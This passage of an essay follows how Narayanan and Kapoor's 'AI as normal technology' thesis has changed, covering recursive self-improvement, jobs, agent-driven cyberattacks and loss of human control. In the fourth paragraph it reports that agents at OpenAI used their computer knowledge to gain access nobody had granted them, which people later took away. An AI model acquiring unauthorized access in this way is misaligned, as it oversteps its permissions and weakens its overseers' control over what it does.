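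Narayanan restated the view in July 2026, in a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. The 2025 essay had made the broader claim that AI's effects would be gradual however fast its methods improved. He and Kapoor had already conceded this exception in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

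He then withdrew most of that concession where the economy was concerned. His second argument was that no milestone a company might reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he told the audience he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement. He thinks the bottlenecks are outside the AI. But if even recursive self-improvement would leave those bottlenecks in place, it is unclear what kind of discontinuity could prove the framework wrong about jobs. He did expect jobs to change radically, with people and AI together achieving a sort of "co-superintelligence".

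The thesis has narrowed on safety. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that agents can cause harm before deployment. They also accept that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They treat cyberattacks by agents as an urgent danger because agents can carry them out on their own. In his September note, Narayanan called "full" recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, the point at which humans could lose control of the process. He thought governments would do better to regulate that than to limit computing power. The 2025 essay did not identify any such point that developers should not pass.

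In October, The Ezra Klein Show introduced Narayanan's position as the claim that AI is at least close enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map. The adoption figures support that modest claim. The episode's title, "Intelligence Isn't Power", is a stronger claim, and July's events count against it to some extent. The agents at OpenAI used their knowledge of computers to get access that nobody had given them. This gave them only a little power, which people then took away, but the agents had gained it without any institution first adopting them.

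The new condition also makes the view harder to apply, because anyone who accepts it needs to know whether AI research has reached the point where the framework stops working. The best evidence on that is inside a few companies, and the one that gave METR access redacted most of what METR found most informative.
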